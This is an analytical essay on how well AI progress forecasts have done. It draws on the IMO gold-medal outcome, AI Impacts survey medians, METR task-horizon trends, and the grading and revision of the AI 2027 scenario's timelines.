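Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a large forecasting tournament. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). One surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are biased, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern:

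| Year of the survey | Median date for machines that can do every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait for general AI shortened by 27 years. If the first forecast had been a good guide, later forecasts would have stayed near 2061 and the wait would have shortened by only eight years. Portfolio's figures show that the biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Each survey had different respondents, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

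A plain extrapolation of METR's first trend was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of its interval was 5 hours.

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have overestimated the pace of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario had AI agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026. Coding agents would then speed up AI research enough for AI to pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. This timeline was somewhat faster than its authors' median forecasts. Unlike Musk's deadlines, the scenario included enough numbers for people to check it along the way.

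*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final phase, from full coding automation to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of over the course of 2027. By the same arithmetic, at 75% it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% even in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure.

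The average hides large differences between measures. In a comment thread at Second Thoughts, one participant noted that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, whereas revenue had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group now interprets METR's study as showing that the speed-up at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within nine months, or one of the two speed-up estimates is badly wrong. We can't yet say which, because the estimates come from different methods and both are very uncertain.

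The group's own forecasts have moved back and forth with the evidence:

| Date of forecast | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | superintelligence by early 2028, in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, in the group's new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028, in Kokotajlo's view, instead of late 2029 |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, in Kokotajlo's view |
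| November 2026 | SAR in 2027, in the view of all the forecasters |

The December dates come from an article by the Japanese technology editor Isshiki, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, who attributes the delay to the new model treating limits on electricity, data centres and chips in more detail. The rows cover different milestones and forecasters, so their dates can't be compared exactly. Still, Lifland's own median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, as he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, with METR's study as the largest of several influences on the group. It is reasonable to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but a date that can move by three years in one revision is uncertain by at least several years, even when the forecaster gives a single year.

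Past forecasts give some support to extrapolating measured trends. METR's horizons grew at least as fast as the first trend implied, and people who expected AI to stay weak at difficult mathematics were wrong. Predictions about the consequences of AI progress have been less accurate. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" got much of the next four years' technical progress roughly right, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author later worked with him on *AI 2027*. But the essay also predicted a flood of AI propaganda, which had not appeared by April 2025. A forecast that AI will move from long software tasks to general AI is also a prediction about consequences, and we can't work out how long that will take from METR's trend, even if the trend stays steady.
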